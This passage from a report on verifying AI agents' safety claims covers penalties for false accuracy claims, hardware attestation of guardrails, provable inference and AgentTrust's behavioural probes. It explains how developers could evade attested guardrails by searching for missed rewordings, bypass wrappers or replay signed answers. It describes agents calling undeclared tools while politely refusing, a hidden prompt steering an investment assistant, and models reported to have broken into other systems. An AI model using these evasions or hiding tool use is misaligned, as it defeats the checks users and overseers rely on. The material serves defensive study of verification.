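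The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, since they could use details of a faster research method. But Anthropic decides which details are too sensitive, and outsiders can't judge whether it has removed more than it needed to. A committee or regulator could read the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the evidence.

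This kind of review also takes a lot of labor. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year. At that rate, reviewing each of the 30 agents in the Index once would take about 16 person-years, and most vendors would have to grant access they currently have little reason to offer.

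## Legal penalties for false safety claims

Governments can examine a vendor's records without its consent and punish it for false claims. Penalties raise L, the loss from exposure in the G − pL model. But two early cases over the advertised accuracy of AI products, one brought by Texas and one by the FTC, ended without a fine.

### A hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses a language model to draft summaries of patients' records. The summaries sometimes include false statements, known as hallucinations. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

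In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with the AI company Pieces Technologies under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Paxton's office called the company's accuracy metrics "likely inaccurate" in its press release, but it gave no measured rate and did not explain how it had reached that view. The public therefore can't tell whether, or by how much, Pieces overstated its accuracy.

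It is hard to prove that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error. To be 95% confident, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

The rate is also hard to interpret without a unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors in all. If the rate applied to individual statements instead, and each summary contained 20, there could be about 1,080 errors.

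Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) adds that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, its known limitations and which misuses could cause harm. It may not mislead anyone about its products' accuracy or testing, or conceal payments to people who endorse them.

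Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In a reply quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said Paxton's announcement misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, so it had built its own. The lack of a common system makes an honest disagreement over the rate more plausible, but it also means that a hospital could not know what "severe" covered unless Pieces explained it.

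The agreement lasts five years, according to Pieces, and the state can cancel it after one year. But Law360 describes the company's duty to show compliance on request as indefinite.

Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Pieces paid no penalty, although the Texas act allows up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum would depend on how a court counted violations. One violation per hospital would make it $40,000 for four hospitals, while one per summary would make it $1 billion for 100,000 summaries. Pieces had announced $25 million in new funding about a week before the settlement became public.

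How violations are counted matters even more when software delegates thousands of tasks based on one sentence. Suppose the payroll vendor earns $20,000 from 2,000 delegations by falsely claiming to be "audited". If the agent card counts as a single violation, a $10,000 fine won't deter the vendor even if it is certain to be caught. If each delegation counts as a violation, the maximum fine is $20 million, and a detection rate of just over 0.1% is enough to deter the vendor, provided it can pay.

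### 98% claimed, 53% measured

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Guessing would average 50% on a test in which half the texts were AI-written. According to the FTC, the developers had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, so a high score on essays would have been little evidence of how well it handled other text.

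The FTC's order, which became final that August, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about the tool's effectiveness, to keep that evidence and to notify customers about the case. Workado did not have to pay anything, but breaking the order could cost it more than $50,000 per violation. As with TRUSTe, the company therefore risks a fine mainly for a second offence.

Anyone with labelled texts can test an AI detector. The payroll agent's promise not to keep files is harder to test from outside, but a regulator can demand the vendor's storage logs.

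### Deception without a lie

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a draft FTC policy of July 2026 states that AI products are not exempt. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the draft restates the test that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose.

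*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC does not have to show that the company knew the claim was false.

This rule removes much of the advantage of not checking. An app developer has no reasonable basis for ticking "Data Not Collected" if they haven't found out what an advertising package sends. An agent vendor also has no reasonable basis for promising "Never stores files" if it hasn't asked whether its model supplier stores them.

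The rule has less effect on vague praise such as "world-class," which isn't an objective claim and which courts generally treat as harmless exaggeration. "Safe" falls between vague praise and an objective claim, and its meaning depends on the context. On a payroll agent's card, "safe for personal data" at least suggests that the vendor has examined how the agent handles such data.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

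In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it had opened that summer, after unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, so the inquiry covers much more than the companies' safety statements.

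The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their own records showed at the time. But Brinsa notes that the agency had not said whether it was preparing a deception or an unfairness case. An unfairness case doesn't require a false statement. The FTC must show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the injury.

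On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. The FTC was still gathering evidence and had not accused Anthropic of breaking the law.

In 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas alleges that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's safety risks and is asking for $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

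### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, prohibits "frontier developers" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Catastrophic risks include a model materially contributing, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

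Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and may not make false or misleading statements about following it. Only these developers face the act's civil penalty, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

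The prohibition does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tests a model thoroughly, reports a low risk and later turns out to be wrong should be protected. A developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless but has never tested it has a weaker defence, because its belief must also be reasonable. "Misleading" also covers some statements that are literally true. For example, a company that ran only one easy test might write that its testing found no dangerous abilities.

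SB 53 does little for the accounting firm. Its payroll vendor probably hasn't trained a frontier model, and leaking 400 payroll files is not a catastrophe under the act. The firm would have to rely on general consumer protection, contract and fraud law.

### When only software reads the claim

Those laws developed around statements that people read. The payroll vendor could argue that its agent card misled nobody, because no person at the accounting firm saw it and a program is not a "reasonable consumer". Brinsa makes a related point that a prompt telling a model it has no internet access isn't advertising, but a sales deck promising customers a contained environment might be.

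The card is closer to the sales deck. The vendor publishes it to attract work from other companies, and the accounting firm bears the loss if it is false. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) points to a Texas provision on statements meant to induce "a person" to enter a contract. A company is legally a person, and the orchestrator acts on the company's behalf. A case may also be possible when the customer is a business. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes that Pieces made its claims to hospitals rather than consumers.

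Some laws already cover communications that only machines read. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations that a person submits to a system designed to respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". Prosecutors must still prove dishonesty, so the act does not cover honest mistakes. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. That act does not address whether someone obtained the contract by deception, but it would be odd to enforce the contract and ignore the false claim that led to it.

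In 2002, regulators also considered a site bound by its P3P policy, but there was little enforcement to test that view.

A claim in metadata is in some ways easier to prove than a salesperson's promise. The orchestrator can keep a copy of the agent's card with its download time, and a signature shows whose key signed it. Researchers can also test whether the claim is material by running the same model on the card with and without the word "audited" and comparing how often it chooses the agent.

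False tool annotations in MCP are harder to penalize. Under the protocol's specification, clients should not trust annotations from untrusted servers, so a server's author can argue that relying on them was unreasonable. Many authors also give their tools away and have no contract with the user. A court could more easily hold a company responsible for a false "read-only" claim about a paid product than a hobbyist for a false `readOnlyHint: true` in a free tool.

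Vendors may not be able to correct a misleading advertisement through metadata. Under its settlement, the healthcare AI company Pieces must make its disclosures noticeable and understandable to an ordinary person (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). A warning in a JSON file that customers never open would probably fail that standard.

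### Anonymous and foreign publishers

The vendor is the obvious party to hold liable, even if the agent generated the false claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Legal penalties help only if someone can find the vendor. A fraudster can register a domain under a false name, publish an agent card and abandon both after a complaint. The FTC can act against foreign companies whose deception is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States, but it may need help from another government to get documents or collect money. Blocking the domain or removing the agent from a registry may be faster, but the vendor can return under a new name.

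A victim might sue the registry instead. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what others post, so it would probably protect a registry that only displays the vendor's words. It would not protect the registry's own statements, such as a "verified" badge. Making registries liable for every card would give them a reason to check vendors, but might also lead them to exclude small vendors that are expensive to check.

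The accounting firm can't pass all responsibility to the vendor either. The FTC warns businesses, in guidance cited by Law360, that they cannot simply blame the developer when an AI product goes wrong. If employees sue over leaked payroll data, a court may ask why the firm gave their files to an unknown agent based on a one-sentence safety claim. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict their orchestrators to vendors they can identify and sue. This would protect them from anonymous fraudsters but make it harder for honest newcomers to find work.

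### Whether liability makes firms say less

A company can avoid liability for false figures by publishing none. Pieces has to explain its metrics only if it advertises them, so it could go back to calling its product "highly accurate" without giving a number. Agent vendors could likewise rely on praise such as "world-class", which gets a tool chosen for about as many tasks as a checkable figure does and carries less legal risk.

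Liability may also discourage testing. Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A company that expects regulators to read an evaluator's files may commission fewer evaluations or limit what the evaluator sees. Few agent developers publish results from their own safety tests, so penalties for errors in those results would fall on the most open developers.

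Penalties that reduce the number of safety claims can make the remaining claims more informative. Suppose 100 vendors claim to be "audited", but only 30 of them are. An orchestrator that picks one at random has a 30% chance of getting an audited vendor. If the threat of penalties deters 60 of the 70 false claimants and 10 of the 30 honest ones, 20 of the 30 remaining claims are true. The chance rises to 67%, and the claim again helps vendors that paid for an audit. This improvement depends on the penalties deterring a larger share of false claimants than of honest ones. If they deterred 20 honest vendors and only 20 false claimants, 10 of the 60 remaining claims would be true, or 17%, making the claim less informative than before.

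Lawmakers can discourage companies from staying silent about safety by requiring disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must publish safety frameworks and can be fined for failing to publish them or for making false statements. Pieces must give its customers a list of known limitations whether or not it advertises a metric. The FTC can also treat withholding information as unfair in some circumstances. However, lawyers can fill required disclosures with warnings too general to help anyone choose.

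An orchestrator can penalise a vendor that discloses nothing, even without a new law. MCP clients that follow the protocol's defaults treat a tool with no annotations as potentially destructive. An orchestrator could likewise assume that an agent keeps every file it receives unless its vendor states otherwise in a dated, signed card. Vendors would then need such a card to get payroll work, and would risk a lawsuit if it was false.

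## Hardware attestation that a guardrail ran

In hardware attestation, a computer's hardware signs a record of the code it is running. This can give anyone relying on an agent evidence with each response, even if the vendor is anonymous. Legal penalties, by contrast, come after the harm and apply only to vendors that can be found. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to support a common safety claim, that an agent runs behind a guardrail. A guardrail is a filter or rule that blocks unsafe inputs, outputs or actions.

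Most of these researchers work at the company Sahara AI, whose project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, illustrates the problem with an invented investment assistant. Labels in the chat window describe the assistant's answers as fact-checked and unbiased, but the developer has switched off the fact-checker and used a hidden prompt to tell the agent to promote shares in the developer's own company. Users see the labels and the answer but have no way to discover either change.

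### From loaded code to a signed document

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code it runs. Even someone who controls the computer's operating system should not be able to read or change what is inside it. Phones use TEEs for fingerprint and face recognition, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single byte of the file produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. When a program starts in a TEE, the platform hashes it and records the hash, called the measurement. The program can later request an attestation document, which contains the measurement and a small amount of data that the program supplies. The platform signs the document with a key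 that the program's owner cannot extract. As with a website's certificate, a chain of signatures links that key to a root certificate that the relying party already trusts. The root belongs to Intel for TDX and to Amazon for Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that Jin and colleagues used.

A measurement shows which program started, but not which program wrote a particular response. The program therefore also hashes the user's message *x* together with the response *r*, and puts the result *d* in the document. A relying party that has the published program *f* then checks three things about the document and its measurement *m*:

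- The signature is valid and leads back to the platform's root certificate.
- *m* = Hash(*f*), so the program that started is the published one.
- *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), so the program gave this response to this message, and nobody has altered either since.

Developers usually want to keep their agents' prompts secret, so the system has a public part and a private part. The public part is a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and controls everything going into and out of the agent. The private part is the agent, which the developer loads after the platform has computed the hash. The hash therefore covers the guardrail but not the agent, so the developer can change the agent at any time without changing the hash.

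### One response on Telegram

Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages, and deployed it on Telegram. In their example, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched cryptocurrency token and asks for an attested answer.

1. *Start-up.* Before any conversation, the developer starts an enclave (Amazon's name for its TEE) from an image that contains a small Linux system and the wrapper program. Amazon's platform measures the image. A start-up script then restricts network access, sets up the guardrail and runs OpenClaw.
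2. *Drafting.* OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave. The proxy applies the guardrail to the user's message, the agent's tool calls and its output, and it forwards requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.1.
3. *Signing.* The agent drafts an answer advising against the investment. It passes the text to another program in the enclave, which hashes it and obtains a signed document from Amazon's platform.
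4. *Delivery.* The user gets the answer and can send a command to receive the full document. The proxy inserts the document into the chat directly, so the language model can't invent one.
5. *Checking.* The user's software checks the signature, the measurement and the hash of the answer. This takes about five milliseconds and does not require a connection to the developer.

Unlike the general design, the Telegram version signs the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer could take an attested "No" from one conversation and present it in another. The document's timestamp limits this only if the user checks it.

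If the enclave issues attestation documents on request, a developer could also run an unguarded agent on a cheap machine and forward to the enclave only the messages that ask for proof. An orchestrator can prevent this by rejecting any response that lacks a document.

Jin and colleagues also simulated cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the document in 100 and the text of the response in another 100. The checks detected every change. The cryptography should guarantee this, so the trials mainly show that the implementation has no obvious bug.

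### Latency and cost

The researchers tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a tool that extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

| Step | In the TEE | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the response in that test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
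| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the response in that test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Signing adds another tenth of a second. Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The delay comes from encryption and from routing all network traffic through proxies.

A developer might switch off a guardrail while still advertising it because the guardrail slows the agent down. Even without a TEE, an answer takes about 18 seconds with a fact check and 2 seconds without one. Impatient users may prefer the faster agent, and they can't see that it skipped the check.

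The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary server that could run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour. Over a year of continuous use, that is about $1,680 instead of $91, plus language model fees in both cases. A payroll vendor that earns $20,000 from a safety claim can afford the difference, but a hobbyist may not be able to.

Attestation is a costly signal in Spence's sense, but only of the fact that the published guardrail ran. A vendor that doesn't run the guardrail can't get a matching document without breaking the hardware. A careless or dishonest vendor that does run it pays the same $1,680 as a careful one.

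### What a valid document proves

If all three checks succeed, a genuine TEE was running the published program, and that program issued the response. If the program sends every response through the guardrail, the guardrail ran before the user saw the response. Verifying that condition requires reading the code, because a hash only identifies the program.

The guardrail can still be wrong, and a response it wrongly passes gets the same valid document as any other. In the researchers' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. About 13% of the examples it passed were unsafe, though that share would be lower in ordinary use if unsafe text is rarer there. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual examples but flagged 39% of the factual ones.

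A developer who acts in bad faith can search for such errors on a private copy of the guardrail, because its code must be public for users to check it. Llama Guard missed 46% of unsafe examples. If each rewording of an unsafe message had an independent 46% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passed would be 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95%. Real rewordings resemble each other, so the attempts would not be independent, but the developer can keep trying for as long as it takes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has found a way past the guardrail and can give users false advice with a valid proof attached.

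The private agent might also disable the guardrail from inside. The platform doesn't measure the agent, and OpenClaw can execute commands. If the wrapper program has a flaw, the developer could load an agent that uses those commands to bypass the wrapper. The researchers suggest restricting the private component to text prompts, which cannot execute anything on their own. This would rule out agents whose private component is code.

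They conclude that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Their company, Sahara AI, is less careful in its marketing, and announces in a promotional article that "AI safety needs proof, not promises." On the project page, the attested version of the invented investment assistant is still labeled "Safety-first AI" and "Neutral & unbiased" in its chat window. Attestation supports neither label, and users could misread a "Guardrail attested" badge as proof of safety, as they once misread the browser padlock.

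### What a relying party still has to trust

Someone who checks an attestation document relies on the company whose root certificate it traces back to. Song (2026), who proposes a cryptographic alternative in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that TEEs shift trust to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing. Jin and colleagues accept this dependence, arguing that the developer already uses Amazon's cloud, so relying on Amazon avoids bringing in another auditor. But the user may have had no say in the developer's choice of Amazon.

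Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on TEEs. Vendors respond by updating the affected firmware, which lets relying parties reject older versions, or by stating that the product doesn't protect against some kinds of attack. NVIDIA, for example, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" on its H100 chip, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. It therefore matters who has physical access to the machine. A developer whose TEE runs in Amazon's data centre never touches the machine, but one who runs it on a server in their own office has both a motive to cheat and access to the chip. An attestation document doesn't normally show whose building the chip is in.

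Somebody also has to read the source code. If a user copies the expected measurement from the developer's website, a match shows only that the developer is running the program that produces that measurement. To connect the measurement to the published code, somebody must build the program from source and get exactly the same bytes. They must then check that no response can bypass the guardrail. Few users will do this, and Jin and colleagues expect most to rely on a wider community's judgement about which guardrails are good. That community may be slow to notice problems, as outsiders were with eMudhra's guessable keys.

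The list of approved measurements must also be kept up to date, because every bug fix changes the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes the freshness of this list among the factors that determine how strong the evidence is. A relying party with an outdated list might reject an honest developer who has just fixed a flaw, or accept one who is still running the flawed version.

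In the researchers' own experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The code inside called it through OpenRouter, a third-party service that passes requests on to language models. The measurement covers the code that sends the request, but not the model that returns the verdict. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the real OpenRouter but not which model processed the text there, so that part of the guardrail still depends on another company's self-declaration.

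### A safety test inside the hardware

A vendor can use the same hardware to prove how a model scored on a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a procedure for vendors and auditors who don't trust each other. The vendor wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that nobody can prepare the model for them. Both encrypt their files and send them to an enclave, which decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single score. The signed document, which the enclave publishes in a public log, ties that score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

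When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave hashes the version the vendor has loaded and stops if it differs from the audited one. The vendor therefore can't switch to a cheaper model and keep the old score, as it could with an AIUC-1 certificate, but every update requires a new test. Proof-of-guardrail lets a developer change the agent without repeating any tests, but gives no score for the agent.

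Schnabl and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In the enclave, the model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On a graphics processor (GPU), it produced 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. Most of that gap arose because Amazon's enclaves ran the model on an ordinary processor, where it cost $2.61 even without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares that ordinary processor with the GPU. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with built-in TEEs.

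Fitting the model into the enclave's memory also required compressing it, and the compressed model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. In the toxicity test, the enclave model gave toxic output in 2.4% of cases. The signed document shows that this figure is genuine, but the auditor still has to decide whether 2.4% is acceptable and whether the 500 prompts resemble what customers will ask.

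### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Instead of relying on the hardware maker, a vendor can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. The vendor commits to a fixed set of secret model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and then proves that the model with these weights produced certain outputs on a public dataset. Anyone can verify the score, but the vendor knows the questions in advance and could train the model on them. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this by keeping the questions inside the enclave.

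The main obstacle to proving which model produced a response has been the computation required. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally.

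Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system and compares the two:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time, relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
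| What one proof covers | By default, one token | The whole response |

A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving a safety test with 500 prompts of that length would cost $32. That is cheap for an annual audit but a lot to add to every payroll file. The ratios in the table are not directly comparable, because each system's overhead is relative to a different model run in a different way.

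Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary models give slightly different results on different hardware. In Solberg's tests, this version produced the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A vendor that wants to prove its responses must therefore serve the whole-number version to customers. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking a random sample of the computation in an unmodified model. But Song acknowledges that, at FlashProve-Next's default settings, a vendor could skip just under half of the work and still pass.

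Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for someone to read the code either. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's security, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the program people run all match.

Existing proofs also cover only a single use of a language model, so a malicious provider could still invent the results of an agent's tool calls, as Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out. For the payroll agent, a proof could show which model added up the overtime, but not what other software on the vendor's machines did with the files. The most immediate use of these proofs may be in combination with TEEs. A proof from OpenRouter's side could show which model gave the safety verdict, a part of the guardrail that the enclave's measurement doesn't cover.

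### Which claims attestation can reach

Attestation is better suited to checking identity claims than the other three kinds. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation adds evidence of which program is responding. It covers only what the platform measured, so in Jin and colleagues' design it identifies the guardrail but not the developer's agent.

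Attestation can also support some claims about behaviour, if the behaviour follows from the code. The Telegram system couldn't support the "Never stores files" claim on the payroll agent's card, because the developer handles messages before they enter the enclave and GPT-5.1 processes them elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues' design is more useful because the customer encrypts the data with a key that only the enclave can use, and each session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage. If the vendor ran its whole payroll agent this way, published the code and kept the language model inside the enclave, the accounting firm could have someone confirm that no part of the program sends the files anywhere else. The firm would then not have to take the vendor's word, though it would still have to trust the chip.

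Other behaviour depends on a language model's outputs and can't be determined by reading the code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's observed actions as well as its code. Its system, designed for supercomputers, checks whether those actions stay within limits derived from the job the agent is authorised to do. This can show that the actions the monitor observed during one job stayed within the limits, but not that the agent will stay within them in the next job.

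Attestation can prove that an enclave calculated a rating from certain data using a published formula, but not that the data are genuine. If 300 of 340 customer reviews are fake, the enclave will calculate the average correctly, but the average will still be misleading.

Hardware attestation can't verify most process and governance claims, because they concern people and events outside the computer. An enclave can't detect whether an auditor visited the vendor, whether the staff follow their security policy or whether a practice complies with the law. It can check an auditor's signature on a report, but the accounting firm's software can do that without a TEE. The exception is an audit that consists entirely of running a program, as in Attestable Audits.

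CCTI, which started in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant, hopes to extend cryptographic proof to organisations by tying data to its source, such as a factory's production records. That would protect the records from later changes, but someone would still have to check that they were accurate when made. The same problem applies to a claim that "a human approves every payment". An enclave could withhold a payment until it received a signature made with the reviewer's key, but it could not detect whether the reviewer had read the payment details or had left the key with a script that approves everything.

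## Spot checks of an agent's behaviour

Attestation can show which program answered a request, but whether an agent keeps to its stated task often depends on what its language model does with each new request. A tester can spot-check this by giving the agent a sample of tasks and recording what it does. If the agent's behaviour contradicts a claim on its card, the tester has evidence that reading the card could not provide.

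The software company Red Hat has built AgentTrust, an open-source tool that automates such tests. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) introduces the tool and cites an audit of the OpenClaw agent's marketplace, which found that 12% of the add-on skills were malicious.

### Probes for a weather agent

AgentTrust starts from the agent's own card. Red Hat's example is a weather agent with one skill, described as "Look up current weather conditions for cities". From this description, AgentTrust generates test messages, called probes, and sends them to the agent as if a user had written them. It uses three kinds:

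- *In-scope probes* ask for the declared task, such as the weather in Paris. The agent should answer.
- *Out-of-scope probes* ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting for 2pm tomorrow. The agent should refuse.
- *Near-miss probes* resemble the declared task but fall outside it. "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" sounds like a weather question, but answering it takes historical records, not current conditions.

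Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses, because an agent is most likely to overstep when a request shares vocabulary with its real job. For the accounting firm's payroll agent, a near miss might be a question about which employee has the highest salary. The answer is in the payslips, but according to its card, the agent provides only overtime totals. An agent that answers could disclose a colleague's pay to anyone who can send it a message.

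### A polite refusal with a hidden tool call

AgentTrust uses a language model to score the text of each response for compliance from 0 to 1, with separate criteria for each kind of probe. AgentTrust also reads the trace, a log of the tools the agent called while it worked.

An agent card lists skills but not tools, so AgentTrust has to work out which tools are legitimate. It records the tools the agent calls during in-scope probes and uses them as a baseline. The judge then decides whether each tool fits a declared skill. For example, `get_weather` fits the weather agent's card, but a tool for sending email does not.

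AgentTrust keeps the text score if the trace shows no violation, and halves it if the agent calls a declared tool in response to a request it should have refused. It cuts the score to zero if the agent calls an undeclared tool, or if it answers an in-scope question from the model's memory without calling the usual tool. The table applies these rules to the weather agent, with invented text scores.

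| Probe | What the agent does | Text score | Score after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Paris | Calls `get_weather` and reports the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weather in Tokyo | Describes the usual climate without calling a tool | 0.6 | 0 |
| Boston's snow last winter | Calls `get_weather` and guesses a total | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hiking trails near Denver | Calls `get_weather` and adds trail recommendations | 0.2 | 0.1 |
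| Schedule a meeting | Calls an undeclared tool, then politely refuses | 1.0 | 0 |

The response to the meeting request gets the highest text score of the five, although it involves the worst violation. The user sees only a reply such as "I can only help with weather-related queries", while the trace shows that the agent first used a tool its card gave no reason to expect. Red Hat considers this the hardest pattern to detect without traces. A single undeclared tool call on any probe reduces the agent's trust score to zero, because the agent could also be using undisclosed tools when it gives good answers.

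A tester who can't see the agent's traces can still catch some violations. The tester could compare the Tokyo answer with a weather service's figures and find it suspicious. But the hidden tool call doesn't appear in the agent's text, so the tester would pass the agent.

Outside testers usually lack traces, since A2A agents do not reveal their tools to the clients that use them. A vendor that does supply traces could leave calls out, because the traces come from its own machines. A trace that lists `get_weather` also doesn't show what the code behind that name does. A tester can get some evidence without the vendor's help by planting markers. Someone testing a payroll agent could put a unique email address in a fake payslip, much as SiteAdvisor did with web forms. A message to that address would show that somebody had passed the payslip on or used its contents, but nothing would arrive if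 the vendor merely kept a copy.

The zero-score rule can penalise honest agents when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly sees an undeclared tool in 1% of probes, and its errors are independent, about 40% of honest agents would get a trust score of zero in a test of 50 probes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Red Hat acknowledges that the baseline is harder to build for agents with dozens of tools, because in-scope probes may never trigger some legitimate ones. It also warns that the judge and the agent may share weaknesses, and that a dishonest agent could learn to write responses that judges score highly.

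So far AgentTrust covers only single exchanges, not long conversations. Red Hat's post describes the method and the patterns it detects but reports no large-scale results, so the tool's error rates and the share of agents that would fail are unknown.

### How many probes are enough

Let q be the share of tasks in which an agent breaks its claim. One probe misses the problem with probability 1 − q, and n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the payroll agent mishandles 2% of its tasks, the chance that 12 probes catch the problem is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%.

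| Share of tasks with a violation | Caught by 12 probes | By 150 probes | By 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 22% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 95% |

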